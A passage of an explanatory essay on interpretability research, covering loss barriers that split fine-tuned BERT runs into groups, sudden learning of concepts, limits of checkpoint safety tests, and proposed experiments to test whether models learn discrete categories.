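As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from B to A. If the loss stays low all the way, the two models lie in the same basin, but if it rises, there is a barrier between them. For example, two models might each have a loss of 0.4 while the halfway mixture has a loss of 0.7, which gives a barrier of 0.3. The researchers grouped models by the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between them.

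They applied this to the 100 fine-tuned BERTs that McCoy and colleagues had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models fell into groups of 88 and 12, which averaged 84.4% and 83.9% accuracy on ordinary examples, but 30% and 10% on pairs with the same words but a different meaning. Barriers in the ordinary loss therefore showed a difference that was barely visible in ordinary accuracy. Barriers in the training loss were informative too, so this method could detect such differences before anyone has written a special test for them.

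The addition and grammar experiments left open whether failed runs have settled on another solution or are only slower to reach the same one. The barriers also help with this question. Juneja and colleagues followed models learning to recognise paraphrased questions. As training continued, some models near the edge of the weaker group drifted towards the stronger one. Those near the weaker group's centre moved closer to it, so at least some runs seem to have settled on another solution.

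The groups are not all-or-nothing, though. Models near the boundary of the better group behaved a little more like the worse group. Even the better group did worse than guessing on the misleading pairs, so it had hardly learned the right rule. On the paraphrase task, the groups averaged 43.6 and 42.4 out of 100 on the special test, a small difference to attribute to separate strategies. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 models stood apart from the rest.

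RoBERTa, a model with BERT's design but longer training, showed barriers of similar height and no clear groups. The groups in BERT largely disappeared when the researchers trained the output layer alone before fine-tuning the rest. A curved path with nearly constant loss could also connect models from the two groups, so the basins are separate only along straight lines.

### Concepts that nobody chose in advance

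In all of these experiments, the researchers already knew which rules to look for. A list of a model's own concepts would have to include ones that nobody had thought of. Sudden learning could help find those, because predictions that improve suddenly at the same time may depend on the same concept. POLCA, the method that splits each token's loss by direction, uses this idea.

In another example from *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers calculated the local learning coefficient, which roughly measures how many weights have to be set precisely, for each attention head of a two-layer transformer throughout training. Heads with the same function had similar curves, which led the researchers to a previously unknown group of heads that memorise common sequences of tokens, including sequences with gaps. They didn't have to specify beforehand what type of head to look for, but the calculation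 takes a lot of compute and has worked only on toy models.

Sparse autoencoders also produce lists of features that nobody chose in advance. According to a listener's notes on *The Information Bottleneck* (2026), Saphra is sceptical of them. She argues that language is so full of patterns that an autoencoder may find ones that belong to the text rather than to the model's processing. The features also change substantially with the autoencoder's random seed.

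Grouping predictions by when they improve doesn't fully avoid this objection. Models learn frequent tokens earlier, so predictions of two unrelated kinds of token could improve together just because the tokens are equally common. Repeating the analysis with a training set that has different token frequencies would help, since predictions that depend on the same concept should still improve together.

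The review also lists three signs of a discrete, specialised mechanism: it appears abruptly in training, its effects emerge abruptly with model size, and runs with different seeds fall into groups. A structure with all three is a strong candidate. But requiring all three would exclude any mechanism that every run learns, because it wouldn't divide the runs into groups. The syntactic attention structure in BERT, one of the best-supported examples of a structure that matters for an ability, shows no sign of dividing them.

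### Safety tests during training

A developer may test a partly trained model for dangerous abilities and continue only if it finds none. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that abrupt learning makes such tests less reassuring. If an ability can appear after a little more training, its absence at one checkpoint is weak evidence that the finished model will lack it. Tests on smaller models have the same problem if an ability can appear with a small increase in size.

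Suppose a developer tests a model after every 10% of training, and an ability goes from absent to fully present within 1% of training. The chance that a test falls during that change is only one in ten, so the developer will usually see no sign of the ability in one test and the complete ability in the next.

Internal structures could give earlier warning of a new ability. If a structure necessary for the ability forms 5% of training earlier than the ability does, the chance that a test falls between the two rises to one in two. The review gives two examples of structures that form first. BERT's syntactic attention structure forms before its grammar improves, and the attention circuits that recall facts form while a model's factual knowledge has temporarily stopped improving.

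However, researchers found nearly all of these warning signs only after training, including the progress measures for grokking. To use them as warnings, a developer would need to know what to look for before the ability exists and how often the same structure forms without the ability following. According to the review, nobody has yet shown that the local learning coefficient, for example, can predict a transition in advance.

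Forecasts based on behaviour have made more progress. Fine-tuning on a task can bring out an ability in smaller models than would otherwise show it. Researchers measured how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, and could then use small models to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. So an ability that appears abruptly can still be predictable, although a developer has to know which ability to forecast.

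Categorical learning would make the finished model easier to describe, but it would make an ability harder to forecast if luck partly determines whether a model learns it in a given run. A trial run that lacks the ability doesn't show that the next run will lack it too.

### Does discrete mean understandable?

Saphra's step from discrete categories to understanding needs an extra assumption, that the categories have short descriptions.

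There are 524,287 ways to divide 20 nouns into two groups. Each division is sharp, but only a few, such as animals versus tools, have a description shorter than the list of nouns. A model could sort its inputs based on how its tokenizer splits words. Researchers might then detect the boundary easily but still be unable to predict which side a new noun would fall on.

Continuous mechanisms can also be easy to understand. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds numbers by rotation, and a short formula describes what it does for every pair of inputs. The curved representations of numbers in language models may turn out to be similarly easy to understand. A graded account can also make precise predictions, as the formula for a falling stone does without sorting its speed into categories.

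A model is understandable, then, if a short description of it works for new cases. Discreteness can help by reducing the number of tests needed. Suppose a researcher knows that a model gets either 95% or 5% of some kind of sentence right. Five test sentences are enough to tell which, with an error rate of about 0.1%. If the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%, estimating it to within five percentage points can take nearly 400 sentences.

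A small test is enough only if there are no intermediate cases, and a researcher needs a larger test to find that out. This also has to be true for each kind of sentence separately. Five sentences with common nouns would not show how the model handles rare nouns unless the researcher already had reason to believe that it treats both alike.

Discreteness also gives researchers a natural cut-off for deciding whether a model has an ability. If training runs form two groups with a wide gap between them, any cut-off in the gap classifies them the same way. Without a gap, someone has to decide how much of an ability counts as having it. A natural cut-off is useful for a safety rule, even if nobody can say what the model's category means.

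### The cost of comparing runs

The evidence for categorical learning comes mostly from models that can be trained many times with little compute. Li and colleagues' bracket models took about 25 hours on a single H100 chip, and the largest transformer had about 153,000 weights. Juneja and colleagues needed about 994 hours of processor time, even though they only fine-tuned an existing model. Each time they compared 100 models in pairs, it took 114 of those hours, and doubling the number of models would roughly quadruple the number of pairs.

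Nobody is likely to train a leading model 50 times for such a comparison. Saphra also told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely share checkpoints from training, and that access to more than one run of a large model is even rarer. In the notes on *The Information Bottleneck*, she says the variation between full-scale runs is essentially unknown. A surprising behaviour in a single model could result from its training method or just its random seed.

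Researchers can save compute by copying a run partway through training. In what the review calls a forked-run experiment, they start several continuations from one checkpoint and change a single factor, such as the data order. Each copy made 90% of the way through training needs only a tenth of the compute of a full run. In earlier work that the review describes, early copies could end up in different basins, while later copies tended to end up in the same one. Forked runs could locate the point at which a model settles on a rule, but late copies can't show what would have happened with a different start.

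Models from different companies offer a rougher comparison. Many models overuse the long dash, for example, so Saphra thinks it is worth looking for a common cause, and she suggests that the unspaced American form saves a token. But models from different companies also differ in data and design, so a difference between them is much harder to explain than a similarity.

Li and colleagues expect random variation to matter less in larger models, though not to disappear. If so, researchers would have fewer differences to study and would probably learn less from individual heads.

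### Results that would count against categories

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that an interpretation should predict failures that existing tests have missed. One of its examples is gender in machine translation, where a system might represent gender directly or infer it from a person's profession. Both explanations can hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, so the way to choose between them is to find unfamiliar inputs on which they predict different behaviour. The claim that a model has learned a category needs the same kind of test:

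- **Coverage after a breakthrough.** If a model has acquired a whole rule for subject-verb agreement, it should soon apply the rule to rare nouns and long sentences as well as to easy ones. If coverage instead spreads from common nouns to rare ones over the rest of training, the breakthrough was only the steepest part of a gradual process.
- **Copies of an intermediate model.** Researchers could take a checkpoint that applies a rule 60% of the time and continue training it with many different data orders. Most of the copies should end near 0% or 100%. If they stay around 60%, the intermediate state is stable.
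- **Differences within a group.** Once a researcher knows which group a model belongs to, its exact position in the group should reveal little more about how it follows the rule. The graded differences that Juneja and colleagues found near the boundary already count against this.

Anyone who thinks learning is categorical should also say in advance when intermediate models will disappear. Otherwise, they can always explain those models afterwards as too small, too briefly trained or trained on data with too little variety. The bracket models would be a good place to start, because so many of the deeper ones lie between the two rules. Li and colleagues found that the models that settled on nesting often did so long after mastering the ordinary strings. If the intermediate models are only late, training them longer should move most of them to one extreme, and at this size the experiment would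 take little compute.
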